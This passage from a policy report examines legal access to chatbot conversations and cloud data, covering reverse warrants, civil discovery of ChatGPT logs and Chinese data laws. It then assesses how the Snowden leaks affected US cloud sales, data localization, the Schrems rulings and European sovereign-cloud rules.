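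The Court rejected the government's argument that it had not conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment because Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location with Google. In its view, people do not give up their privacy just by using the ordinary features of a phone, and users reasonably regard location records as their own. It compared these records to e-mails, documents and photographs that people keep on Google's servers.

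Chatbot conversations resemble e-mails and documents at least as closely as location records do. The ruling also weakens the main argument against protecting them, which is that people choose what to type. But the Court did not consider chatbots, so their status is still formally open. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the decision may also affect warrants for search terms, because the decision casts serious doubt on the idea that sharing digital data with a company removes constitutional protection.

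Even a clear victory for chatbot users would not end reverse warrants. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant for Chatrie's data was valid, so police may still be able to write reverse warrants that satisfy the Constitution. Courts can also admit evidence from a defective warrant if officers relied on it in good faith. Justice Alito, who dissented, expected the evidence against Chatrie to be admitted on that ground.

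### Safety flags as evidence

Misuse monitoring also creates a record of which users look dangerous to the provider, which investigators might want. If the provider keeps its classifier results, police could ask for every account flagged for violence or weapons. Without those flags, they would have to guess which words a dangerous person might have typed. No public case shows a government making such a demand.

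A judge should be reluctant to approve a warrant demanding a list of unknown suspects, because a warrant requires a fair probability of finding evidence. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 of the classifier's flags pointed to a real plan. Section 702 has no probable-cause test, but it works through selected targets, so it is not an obvious way to demand such a list.

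Flags could still harm someone who is already under investigation. If a provider hands over a conversation with a label such as "attack planning", the label may influence how an officer reads an ambiguous sentence. Investigators might also treat the label as account data and try to get it with a subpoena. Pfefferkorn's reasoning suggests they would need a warrant, because a label that describes what a conversation is about reveals part of its content.

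### Private lawsuits reach the same logs

Civil lawsuits can also expose the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the police. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in such cases each side can demand relevant records from the other. The 2025 order to preserve deleted chats came from this lawsuit. In December 2025, according to Christakis, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give the opposing lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Within three months the demand had grown to 108 million, which may or may not include the first 20 million.

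Nearly all of these conversations come from people who are not involved in the lawsuit. The larger demand is for de-identified conversations, but someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an employer may be recognizable without a name. This disclosure is much larger than any known criminal warrant for chatbot data, although the lawyers are looking for evidence about OpenAI rather than its users.

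Chatbot records can also matter in a divorce or a dispute with an employer. US law has no "AI privilege" like the one that protects conversations with a lawyer. Courts have disagreed about whether people who use a chatbot to prepare their own case can keep that work from the other side.

### Compelled cooperation in China

Users who switch from an American provider to a Chinese one become subject to China's powers to demand data instead of America's. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. The agencies must follow approval procedures, but these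 laws do not require them to get an independent court's approval first. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the agencies can demand it. Lawyers disagree about how far the general duty in the intelligence law extends, particularly to Chinese companies' operations abroad. As with Section 702, the public cannot tell whether the authorities have used these powers to obtain chatbot conversations. A Chinese company would also find it harder than an American one to challenge a demand in court or tell its users about it.

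## Did customers leave US cloud companies after 2013?

The Snowden disclosures were an earlier test of whether people leave a provider once they learn who can obtain their data. Many foreign businesses rented computing power, storage or software from US cloud companies. After the PRISM story broke in June 2013, analysts predicted that a large share of these customers would leave.

Most customers stayed. US companies did lose some business abroad, mainly in network hardware, government contracts and outsourcing, but nobody has reliably measured how much more they would have sold without the 2013 leaks.

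### The forecasts of 2013

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that develops good practice for secure cloud computing, polled its members online between 25 June and 9 July 2013 (*US tech firms losing business over PRISM*, 2013). Almost 500 people responded (Cloud Security Alliance, *Government Access to Information*, 2013). SC Media reported the answers of the 207 who lived outside the United States. Of these, 56% said their company would be less likely to use a US provider, 10% had already cancelled a project with one, and 31% said the leaks had not affected their plans.

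Ten per cent of 207 is about 21 people. They belonged to a security association, so they probably worried about surveillance more than the average customer did, and they answered while the story was still front-page news. The percentages also give every respondent equal weight, whether they cancelled a small trial or a contract worth millions.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used the poll to produce the best-known forecast. Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, estimated that US cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion by 2016. The calculation for each year was simple:

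loss = foreign cloud market × (US share expected before the leaks − US share expected after them)

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud market | $75.9 billion | $84.8 billion | $113.9 billion |
| US share expected before the leaks | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| US share after the leaks, low estimate | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| US share after the leaks, high estimate | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Loss, low estimate | $3.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $11.4 billion |
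| Loss, high estimate | $3.8 billion | $8.5 billion | $22.8 billion |

In the high estimate for 2016, for example, US companies lose 20 percentage points of a $113.9 billion market, or $22.8 billion. The estimates depend on the 10- or 20-point loss, which Castro based on the poll. Since 10% of foreign respondents had cancelled a project and 56% were less likely to use a US provider, he thought it reasonable to expect US companies to lose 10 to 20% of the foreign market. Castro admitted that the data were "still thin", and a company that cancels one project may keep all its others.

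He already expected the US share to fall to 75% by 2016 as foreign rivals grew, so a falling share would not have proved him right. Rising sales were also consistent with his forecast, because the market was expanding so fast that even his high estimate had US companies' foreign revenue growing slightly, from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $62.6 billion in 2016.

The market research firm Forrester soon published a much larger estimate of $180 billion. In *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, its analyst James Staten started with ITIF's $35 billion and added $10 billion for US businesses that might choose foreign providers for their overseas operations. He also assumed that customers would avoid providers in other countries with similar surveillance, which would cost non-US cloud, hosting and outsourcing companies about $100 billion. These parts add up to $145 billion, and reach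 $180 billion only if a separate $35 billion for non-US cloud companies comes on top of the $100 billion.

More than half of the $180 billion was therefore not a loss to American companies. Staten himself called the picture "probably unrealistic", because most businesses valued outsourcing and cloud services more than they feared government spying. Others repeated the number without these qualifications. New America's *Surveillance Costs* (2014), a think tank's report on the damage from NSA programmes, warned of losses of billions of dollars over the next few years. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* gave the report's range for cloud companies as $22 billion to $180 billion.

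### What happened to US cloud sales

A year after the leaks, US cloud companies were growing quickly. Capacity Media, a telecoms trade publication, reviewed their mid-2014 results and found that revenue had risen 147% in a year for Microsoft's Azure cloud service and 36% for Salesforce. No listed US company with a large cloud business had reported a threat to its main revenues. But these were mostly worldwide figures, so strong US sales could have hidden weak sales abroad.

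The companies had a motive to stress the damage to their business because they were pressing Washington to limit surveillance, but they also had to reassure their investors. Google and Facebook told Reuters privately that they had seen no significant effect on revenue.

In 2015 Forrester published its first survey of foreign customers about PRISM. *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) estimated the lost revenue of US cloud and outsourcing companies at $47 billion over three years. Cloud services accounted for just over $500 million of this, or about 1%. Traditional outsourcers, which run a client's computer systems under contract, bore most of the loss.

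The earlier $180 billion included foreign companies' losses, so it isn't a good match for the $47 billion, though people often compare the two. A better comparison is between Forrester's $500 million and ITIF's forecast, since both cover US cloud companies between 2014 and 2016. Forrester's figure is about a fortieth of ITIF's low estimate. It is still an estimate of what customers would otherwise have spent, and Forrester published it halfway through the period.

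Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* reports that fewer than a third of non-US companies had moved their data away from US partners. Forrester took this to mean that the alarm had been exaggerated. But if the share was close to a third, many companies had reacted, and it is puzzling that cloud providers lost so little. Some companies may have moved only their most sensitive files, or moved data away from outsourcers while their use of US cloud services kept growing.

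Customers could move their data without leaving their US cloud provider. In another survey, NTT Communications, a Japanese telecoms company that sells cloud services itself, asked 1,000 technology managers in five countries about their reaction to Snowden. According to Capacity Media, 31% had decided to move data to where they knew it would be safe. A German company could do that by moving its data from an American provider's data centre in Virginia to the same provider's data centre in Ireland, and the provider would keep the customer.

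Four US companies gained cloud market share in Western Europe, whereas ITIF had forecast that the US share would fall. CIO's *U.S. cloud vendors adjust to Snowden effect, Privacy Shield* (2016) reported the research firm IDC's finding that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM had together increased their share of the region's cloud infrastructure market by a third, to 40% in 2015. Their combined revenue there had grown two and a half times since the leaks, to more than $2 billion.

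If IDC's two growth figures cover the same period, the whole market must have grown to about 1.9 times its earlier size (2.5 ÷ 1.33). The other providers' share would have fallen from 70% to 60%, but their sales would have risen by about 60%. So European cloud companies could truthfully report a rush of new customers after Snowden even though the American companies were growing faster.

IDC's figures also suggest that ITIF had expected too large a market. Castro cited a forecast that Western Europeans would spend $47 billion on cloud computing in 2015. IDC put the region's public cloud revenue that year at $15 billion, as TelecomTV reported. The two firms probably defined cloud computing differently, but if the market was about a third of the size ITIF expected, the same drop in share would have cost US companies about a third as much.

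### European providers since 2017

Synergy Research Group, a US firm that tracks cloud revenue, provides a longer record in *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European companies' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed about the same. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of the European market by 2025.

Europe's cloud companies grew throughout this period. The market became six times as large between 2017 and 2024, so their revenue rose by a factor of

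6 × 15% ÷ 29% ≈ 3.1

which matches Synergy's statement that it more than tripled. The amounts for 2017 in the table below follow from the 2024 total and the sixfold growth.

| | 2017 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cloud market | about €10 billion | €61 billion | 6 times |
| European providers' revenue | about €3 billion | about €9 billion | 3.1 times |
| All other providers' revenue | about €7 billion | about €52 billion | 7.2 times |

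An older release, Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Double in Size but Lose Market Share* (2021), gives slightly different market shares for European providers, 27% at the start of 2017 and well under 16% by mid-2021. By either set of numbers, most of the decline came within about four years. During those years Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which also covers data stored in Europe, but European customers kept giving most of their new business to US companies.

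These figures begin in 2017, so they don't cover what customers did immediately after the leaks. Worries about American access to data may have contributed to the levelling off since 2022 by helping European companies keep some customers. Synergy's own explanation is that these companies have mostly settled into serving local groups with specific needs, sometimes as partners of the big US providers.

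Synergy does not appear to have published a newer European figure. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026), from June, still cites the July 2025 release. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports that a draft European Commission text from the same month also gives a fall from 29% to 15% and no change since. The article puts the three US leaders above 70%. Synergy's more recent worldwide figures, reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), show that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, down from 62% a year earlier.

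Europeans have shown more interest in local alternatives since 2025. Nextcloud, a German maker of file-sharing software, told reporters that demand had grown fivefold since Donald Trump's second term began. T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, reported that demand for its sovereign cloud services, which are designed to be beyond the reach of foreign governments, had more than quadrupled since mid-2025. Both companies have a commercial interest in publicizing such growth, and the multiples are hard to interpret without the starting figures.

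The contracts so far are small. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. That is at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of what Europeans spent on cloud infrastructure in 2024. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) reported in November that the alternatives are growing but are still a fraction of the size of the three US companies.

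### Sales that US companies lost

The clearest loss was a government contract. In June 2014 the German government decided to stop buying internet services for some of its departments from Verizon, the phone company in the first Snowden story. An interior ministry spokesman said this was partly because there were signs that Verizon was legally required to provide certain things to the NSA. Customers rarely give their reasons so openly. The decision may not have kept German officials' messages from the NSA, however, since Der Spiegel had reported that German intelligence worked closely with the agency.

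Makers of network hardware also had trouble, particularly in China. Leaked documents described secret NSA surveillance tools in American equipment, and router buyers may fear a hidden back door more than a legal demand. Cisco, which makes routers and switches, reported a 10% fall in its Chinese sales in 2013. Its chief executive, John Chambers, told investors he thought the NSA revelations were "a factor in China". Qualcomm's chief executive said much the same about its chip sales there, although he expected them to keep growing.

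China had motives besides the Snowden leaks for buying less from American companies. The United States had restricted purchases from the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, and Capacity Media suggests that Beijing may have been retaliating. The Chinese government also wanted its banks to replace IBM, Oracle and EMC products with domestic ones. Cisco had 60 products on one of China's state purchasing lists in 2012 and none in 2014. The leaks may have caused some of this change, or given officials a justification for a policy they already wanted.

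Small companies were more exposed, since a few worried customers could make up much of their business. At ServInt, a web-hosting company in Virginia, foreign customers fell from 60% of the business to nearly 30%. If its American business stayed the same size, it lost about 70% of its foreign business. Some small European competitors gained. Runbox, a Norwegian e-mail service that refuses foreign court orders, reported a 34% annual increase in customers. Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company, reported 45% more revenue in the month after the PRISM story.

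ITIF used many of these losses in 2015 to argue that its forecast had been too low. In *Beyond the USA Freedom Act*, Castro and McQuinn (2015) wrote that the harm would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but they gave no new total. Castro told Fortune (2015) that ITIF could not put an upper limit on the figure because the losses had no end in sight.

The 2013 forecast was about cloud computing, but the 2015 claim covers the whole US technology industry, and its examples extend beyond that industry. One is a Brazilian order for fighter jets that Boeing lost to the Swedish company Saab in December 2013. Even if the whole order belonged in the total, it would not be evidence about cloud sales. Governments also consider many things besides surveillance when they choose a fighter jet.

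Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Castro and McQuinn mention that Salesforce lost a German insurance company as a customer and ran a $124 million deficit in the quarter after the leaks. The lost customer is relevant, but the deficit may not be. A company can lose money by spending heavily while its sales rise, and Salesforce's revenue grew by 36% over the year to mid-2014.

The larger problem is that Castro and McQuinn collected cases of harm. The Verizon case alone is enough to establish that US companies lost business because of the leaks, but to estimate the total, ITIF would have needed a representative sample of customers, including those who stayed or spent more. Forrester's survey was closer to that. It found large losses among outsourcers and small ones in cloud services, which fits many of ITIF's examples reasonably well.

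### Would US companies have grown faster without the leaks?

The four US companies could have lost sales because of Snowden's leaks even though their market share rose from 30% to 40%. IDC's figures imply that Western Europe's cloud infrastructure market was worth roughly $5 billion in 2015, since the four companies earned about $2 billion from their 40% share. If they would have reached 45% without the leaks, they lost about $250 million in 2015 alone.

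Carsten Casper, a German analyst at the research firm Gartner who advised US cloud companies on Europe, told CIO that cloud computing would have grown faster there without the Patriot Act, Snowden's disclosures and the disputes over transatlantic data rules. He knew the customers well but gave no estimate of the difference.

Distrust of US cloud companies was older than Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001, had widened the US government's powers to obtain records, and European competitors used it in their marketing. In 2011 the head of T-Systems was promoting a German cloud that "no American can get to". When the US company Rackspace built data centres in Australia in 2012, a local rival warned customers about the same law. According to the full headline of Nextgov's *US Firms Worry Edward Snowden Is Wrecking Their Business*, the Patriot Act was already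 doing so.

Lieberman Software, a security company, surveyed IT professionals before and after the leaks. In November 2012, 48% said that fear of government snooping discouraged them from using the cloud, Vigilance Security Magazine reported. By March 2014, only a third were keeping company data out of the cloud for that reason. Lieberman concluded that trust had increased despite the scandal. Different people may have answered the two surveys, so the fall is not conclusive. The 2012 result is also a reason to read the 2013 polls cautiously. Nearly half of respondents were already uneasy before the leaks, so the Cloud Security Alliance's 56% probably included many people whose opinion had barely changed.

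This earlier distrust also complicates any comparison of sales before and after June 2013. If fear of US surveillance was already reducing sales in 2012, the comparison would measure only the additional sales lost because of the leaks, and the total lost to distrust could be larger.

Price cuts make the sales figures even harder to interpret. In spring 2014 Amazon cut its cloud prices by 28 to 51%, depending on the service, and Google cut its prices by about as much. Customers' use of Amazon's cloud then grew by almost 90% in a year, but revenue in the reporting segment that included its cloud business grew by only 37%. Someone looking for a Snowden effect could have mistaken the price cuts' effect on revenue for one. Lower prices may also have persuaded worried customers to stay.

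Many customers had few alternatives. Synergy estimates that US cloud companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, and its chief analyst, John Dinsdale, says that no European company has come close to the scale and long-term commitment needed to challenge them. Le Monde Informatique also points to the US companies' wider range of services and to customers having built their own systems around those services. A customer with few alternatives may distrust its provider and still renew the contract, so a stable market share does not show that customers still trusted their providers.

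The same difficulty affects the debate about US technology in Europe today. According to *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026), an article on the German trade site speicherguide.de, US makers of storage and other infrastructure are reporting record results, but reliable figures for Europe are mostly missing. AI companies' enormous spending on data centres, mainly in the United States, could hide a decline in European orders.

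### The evidence from share prices

Researchers can try to separate the effect of the leaks from everything else that was happening, and one study did so with share prices. Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015), in *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, searched five newspapers for reports between June 2013 and March 2014 that linked a listed company to NSA surveillance. They found 27 usable cases. For each company, they used the previous 150 trading days to work out how its shares normally moved with the stock market. They then calculated an "abnormal return" for each day around the news:

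abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Here *β* is how strongly the share price usually follows the market, and *α* is the share's usual return when the market does not move. If a share with *α* = 0 and *β* = 1 rises by 0.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is −0.5%.

The companies' shares lost an average of about 0.5% in abnormal returns from the day before the news through the day itself. The loss was statistically significant, but only at the 10% level in the test better suited to the data. One day later, the average loss had shrunk to 0.4% and was no longer significant. Investors evidently did not expect the revelations to do these companies much lasting harm.

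The sample is small, and its 27 cases are not fully independent because the news broke on only 12 dates. Six of the cases come from a single day in December 2013. If technology shares fell that day for another reason, all six would be affected. The study had no control group of similar companies that the newspapers had not mentioned. It also mixed companies that had supplied data with companies that the agencies had spied on, such as the Brazilian oil company Petrobras.

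Share prices reflect only what investors expected customers to do. Nobody appears to have published an econometric study of what cloud customers did after the leaks, or of US cloud exports. A good study would compare how much similar foreign businesses spent with US and non-US providers before and after June 2013, ideally using the providers' billing records. Without such a study, Forrester's survey probably gives the best available estimate for cloud services, and it suggests that US providers lost some business, but not much.

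### Encryption instead of exit

Customers who worried about the NSA could encrypt their data instead of leaving. More than 90% of the companies in Forrester's 2015 survey said the leak had led to more use of encryption. In August 2013, eWeek's *NSA Snooping Likely to Damage U.S. Cloud Services Industry* had already reported a surge of interest in companies such as CipherCloud, which encrypt data for cloud customers. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told CIO that he had struggled to get European customers to encrypt their data before Snowden's leak, and that the conversation became much easier afterwards.

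How much encryption protects a customer depends on who has the key. If a company encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the key itself, a provider that receives a court order can hand over only scrambled data. The government would have to go to the customer, who would then know about the demand. If the provider keeps the key, encryption helps against thieves and the tapping of cables between data centres, but the provider can decrypt the files when the law requires it. Forrester's 90% covers encryption technologies in general, so some of those companies may have remained as exposed to legal demands as before.

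US providers also spent money to keep foreign customers. IBM planned 15 new data centres abroad for clients who did not want their data in the United States. Amazon won the energy company Enel as a customer by promising to keep its data in Germany. Microsoft went further and had Deutsche Telekom operate a German data centre that Microsoft owned. Market shares do not reflect what these companies spent on buildings and partnerships because of customers' distrust.

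Customers of AI companies can rarely protect their data by holding the encryption keys themselves, because a chatbot, unlike a backup service, usually has to process the unencrypted file.

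## What did data localization laws change?

The Snowden disclosures had a more lasting effect on governments than on cloud customers. Several governments passed or considered data localization laws, which require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. The European Union's highest court twice struck down the rules under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States. These measures changed where many companies keep data and which companies may host it for public bodies. They did less to keep foreign governments from accessing the data, and in some countries they made access easier for the home government.

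ITIF, the think tank behind the 2013 cloud forecast, counted 35 countries with localization rules in 2017 and 62 in 2021. The Snowden leaks cannot explain all of this growth. Some rules are older than the leaks, such as a 2011 instruction from China's central bank that banks keep personal financial information in the country. ITIF, which opposes such laws, estimated that each extra point on its index of data restrictions lowers a country's trade output by 7% over five years. Countries that restrict data may restrict trade in other ways, so the figure could include the effects of other policies.

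### Brazil, Russia and China

| Country | Date | Duty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Proposed in 2013, dropped in March 2014 | The government could have ordered companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil | None, because the clause never became law |
| Russia | Passed in July 2014, in force from September 2015 | Store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia and tell the regulator where they are | Russia blocked LinkedIn; other companies reportedly moved data |
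| China | Passed in November 2016, in force from June 2017 | Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal and "important" data in mainland China | Apple and others moved Chinese customers' data to local partners |

Brazil had the most direct reason to propose data localization. In September 2013, news reports based on Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and the oil company Petrobras. Her government responded by adding a localization clause to an internet bill already before Congress. Internet companies objected to the cost of building data centres in Brazil, and after a few months of bargaining the government dropped the clause to get the bill passed. The final law makes foreign companies follow Brazilian privacy rules when they collect data in Brazil, wherever they store it.

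Russia enforced its data localization law against LinkedIn, which had more than 6 million registered users there. Moscow courts ruled against the company in August and November 2016, and on 17 November the regulator, Roskomnadzor, told telecoms companies to block the site, according to Elterman's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*. ZwillGen's *Russia Steps Up Enforcement of Data-Localization Law* (2016) criticizes the courts for ruling without hearing evidence. IBTimes UK's *Russia to block access to LinkedIn following court ruling on user data* reports that Roskomnadzor claimed Google, Uber, eBay and Booking.com had already taken steps to move data to Russia.

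Fortune (2016) reported that the Russian government presented the law as protection for Russians' personal data, while critics saw it as an attack on social networks. Many companies besides LinkedIn kept Russians' data abroad. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2016) reproduces a news report that many observers thought the regulator had singled out LinkedIn to put pressure on the others. The Kremlin denied that the ban was censorship. But storing data in Russia puts it within reach of the country's security services, and the government was tightening its control over the internet at the time, so foreign surveillance was probably more a pretext for the law than its cause.

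China had mixed motives for requiring data localization, as it did for cutting back on American network equipment. Its Cybersecurity Law requires a security assessment before operators of critical infrastructure send personal or important data abroad.

Apple's response shows how localization can weaken users' protection. In February 2018 it moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government and began storing the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities who wanted the contents of an account had previously had to go through the US legal system, but now they could use Chinese law. The move may have given users slightly more protection from the NSA, but it left them with much less protection from the Chinese police.

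### The European route through the courts

The European Union restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, but it has no general localization law. If the European Commission declares a country's protection adequate, companies can send data there without further safeguards.

In 2000 the European Commission accepted Safe Harbour, a scheme under which US companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles. After Snowden's disclosures, Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection authority that US law did not protect the data Facebook's Irish subsidiary sent to America. The authority rejected the complaint because the Commission had approved Safe Harbour, and the case eventually reached the Court of Justice.

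The Court of Justice of the European Union declared the Safe Harbour decision invalid on 6 October 2015. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015), US data protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and the Commission had never established that it was. Safe Harbour bound only the companies that joined it, not the US authorities. Companies had to break their Safe Harbour promises when these conflicted with US national security requirements. Europeans also had no legal way to see, correct or erase the data that US authorities held about them.

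A replacement, Privacy Shield, followed in 2016, with an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down too, in Schrems II on 16 July 2020. The Court found that US surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the people they targeted could not enforce their rights in court (*The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). It also found that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not give the intelligence services binding orders.

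The Court still allowed companies to use standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient abroad promises to protect the data. But a contract cannot bind the NSA, so the exporter must first check whether local law allows the recipient to keep its promises. If it doesn't, the exporter must stop the transfer, and if the exporter fails to, the data protection authority must stop it.

In the ten years after Snowden's disclosures, Schrems won twice in Europe's highest court, but Facebook never had to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States. Its parent company, Meta, kept using standard clauses for almost three years after the second judgment. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers. Before the deadline, the Commission approved a third agreement that made the transfers lawful again.

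### Will the current agreement survive?

The third agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. More than 3,700 organizations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The framework relies on President Biden's 2022 executive order limiting surveillance and on a Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints and is part of the US Justice Department rather than the judiciary.

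Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost on 3 September 2025. The court found that US protection was adequate when the Commission made its decision, according to *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025) by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. That reasoning leaves room for a new challenge based on what has happened in Washington since 2023. Nash's *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (2025) considered the framework politically fragile even after the ruling.

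Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

1. The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent.
2. The review court is not a tribunal "previously established by law".
3. US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.
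4. The president can secretly change the purposes for which they do so.

The appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026. The third ground may be the hardest for the Commission, because satisfying it would require something the United States has never offered. The first two concern the design of the review court, which the United States could change without giving up any surveillance.

The framework faced another threat on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The FTC enforces US companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. Schrems's organization noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* called on the Commission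 to withdraw the decision. The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, asked for a review in July, and by August Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new case.

A Commission official, Louisa Klingvall, replied that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access. She is right that the FTC does not supervise the NSA. But noyb also points out that the review court's independence rests only on an executive order, which President Trump could change at any time. If the Court of Justice decides that protection must not depend on the president's goodwill, both the commercial and government-access parts of the framework would be at risk.

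### A European server under American control

European companies could avoid most of these transfer rules by keeping data in Europe. But under the CLOUD Act, the data is still subject to US law if an American company controls it.

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry pressed Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French approval. "No, I can't guarantee it," he replied in French, according to the inquiry's report summary, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. He added that no European company or public body had yet been affected, the French site ActuIA reported.

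Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, gave a fuller defence under oath in May 2026, before a National Assembly inquiry that Latombe chaired (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She stressed the legal limits on CLOUD Act demands and said that Microsoft challenges requests that are too broad or conflict with another country's law. She also testified that Microsoft had never given a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities.

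Her description of the CLOUD Act is mostly fair, but Section 702 does not have the same limits. Classified orders also make a denial hard to check, since the head of a French subsidiary might not know about a secret directive to the parent company.

In 2015, Microsoft announced a German cloud service meant to take customer data out of its own control. Microsoft owned the technology, but T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, acted as trustee and controlled access to the data. Microsoft's engineers could see customer data only with permission from T-Systems or the customer. If a US court had demanded the data, Microsoft could have argued that it had no power to produce it.

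No public case tested that argument. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and lacked some features because it was isolated. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed it in 2021, steering customers towards ordinary data centres in Germany. The service offered German buyers strong protection from US legal demands, but too few wanted it at that price to keep it going.

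### France's ownership test

France has gone further than most countries in specifying who may control a sovereign cloud. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud qualification to services that meet technical and legal requirements. A single shareholder based outside the EU may own at most 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together may own at most 39%. Google executive Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes told the National Assembly that his company could therefore never qualify on its own.

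US technology can still qualify if another company runs it. Google supplied the technology for S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales. Google has an observer's seat on the S3NS board but no vote or veto. S3NS received the qualification in December 2025. Orange and Capgemini set up a similar company, Bleu, using Microsoft's technology.

| Arrangement | Who runs the service | Could a US order to the technology company reach the data? |
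|---|---|---|
| US provider's data centre in Europe | The US provider | Yes, if the provider controls the data |
| Microsoft's German trustee cloud | T-Systems, with Microsoft's technology | Probably not, but nobody tested it |
| S3NS and Bleu | French companies, with US technology | Probably not, since the US company has no operational control |
| European provider with its own technology | The European provider | No US technology company is involved |

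None of these arrangements rules out spying. US agencies can also collect data abroad without any company's help, and a European provider with a large American business may itself fall under US jurisdiction. The French senators' objection to Bleu was that its American supplier could cut off the technology. This fear grew in May 2025, when the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to his Microsoft e-mail account. Microsoft's president denied that the company had cut off services to the court.

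SecNumCloud services cost about 25 to 40% more than the same provider's services without the qualification, according to Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate. A bill would have required sovereign hosting for all public data. Richard's committee limited the requirement to sensitive data, exempted municipalities with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and delayed it until 2030. ANSSI had told the committee that foreign powers are not equally interested in all public data. The French competition authority also warned that the cost of qualifying could shut out new European companies, which such rules are meant to help.

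### The dispute over EU cloud certification

An attempt to adopt a similar test for the whole EU ended in deadlock. Bômont (2025), in *Technical is political*, follows the dispute over the European cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS). The first draft, in December 2020, required providers only to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to it. The Commission then asked that providers seeking the highest certificate also keep data in the EU, have their headquarters in Europe and be majority-owned by Europeans.

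France, Italy, Spain and Germany supported a sovereignty requirement in the EU scheme. Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden objected in July 2022 that it brought politics into a technical scheme and excluded too many companies. Twelve countries opposed a May 2023 draft that included localization and the primacy of European law. The next draft, in March 2024, dropped the sovereignty requirement and left the matter to national regulators. The EU had still not adopted the scheme by November 2025.

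The certificate would be voluntary, but EU law lets governments require it for critical organizations, so much public business was at stake. Bômont attributes the split partly to industrial interests. French companies had invested heavily in meeting SecNumCloud's rules, while the Netherlands and Poland had agreements with large US providers. Countries also worried about different threats. Russian hackers regularly attack the Baltic states, and the best security products available to them often come from American companies. Estonia's government could reasonably worry more about those attacks than about a US warrant.

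Donald Trump's return to the presidency has led some European governments to reconsider their reliance on American technology companies. In June 2025 Denmark, which had opposed the sovereignty requirement, announced that it would start moving government systems from Microsoft to open-source software. Dutch members of parliament proposed running at least 30% of government systems on Dutch or European clouds. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had already begun to leave Microsoft. The Commission was also preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act and a cloud policy for the public sector. These governments were reacting at least as much to the risk of losing access to American services as to the risk of surveillance. Concern about surveillance had not persuaded Denmark or the Netherlands to support the stricter rules in 2022.

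### How far public bodies have moved

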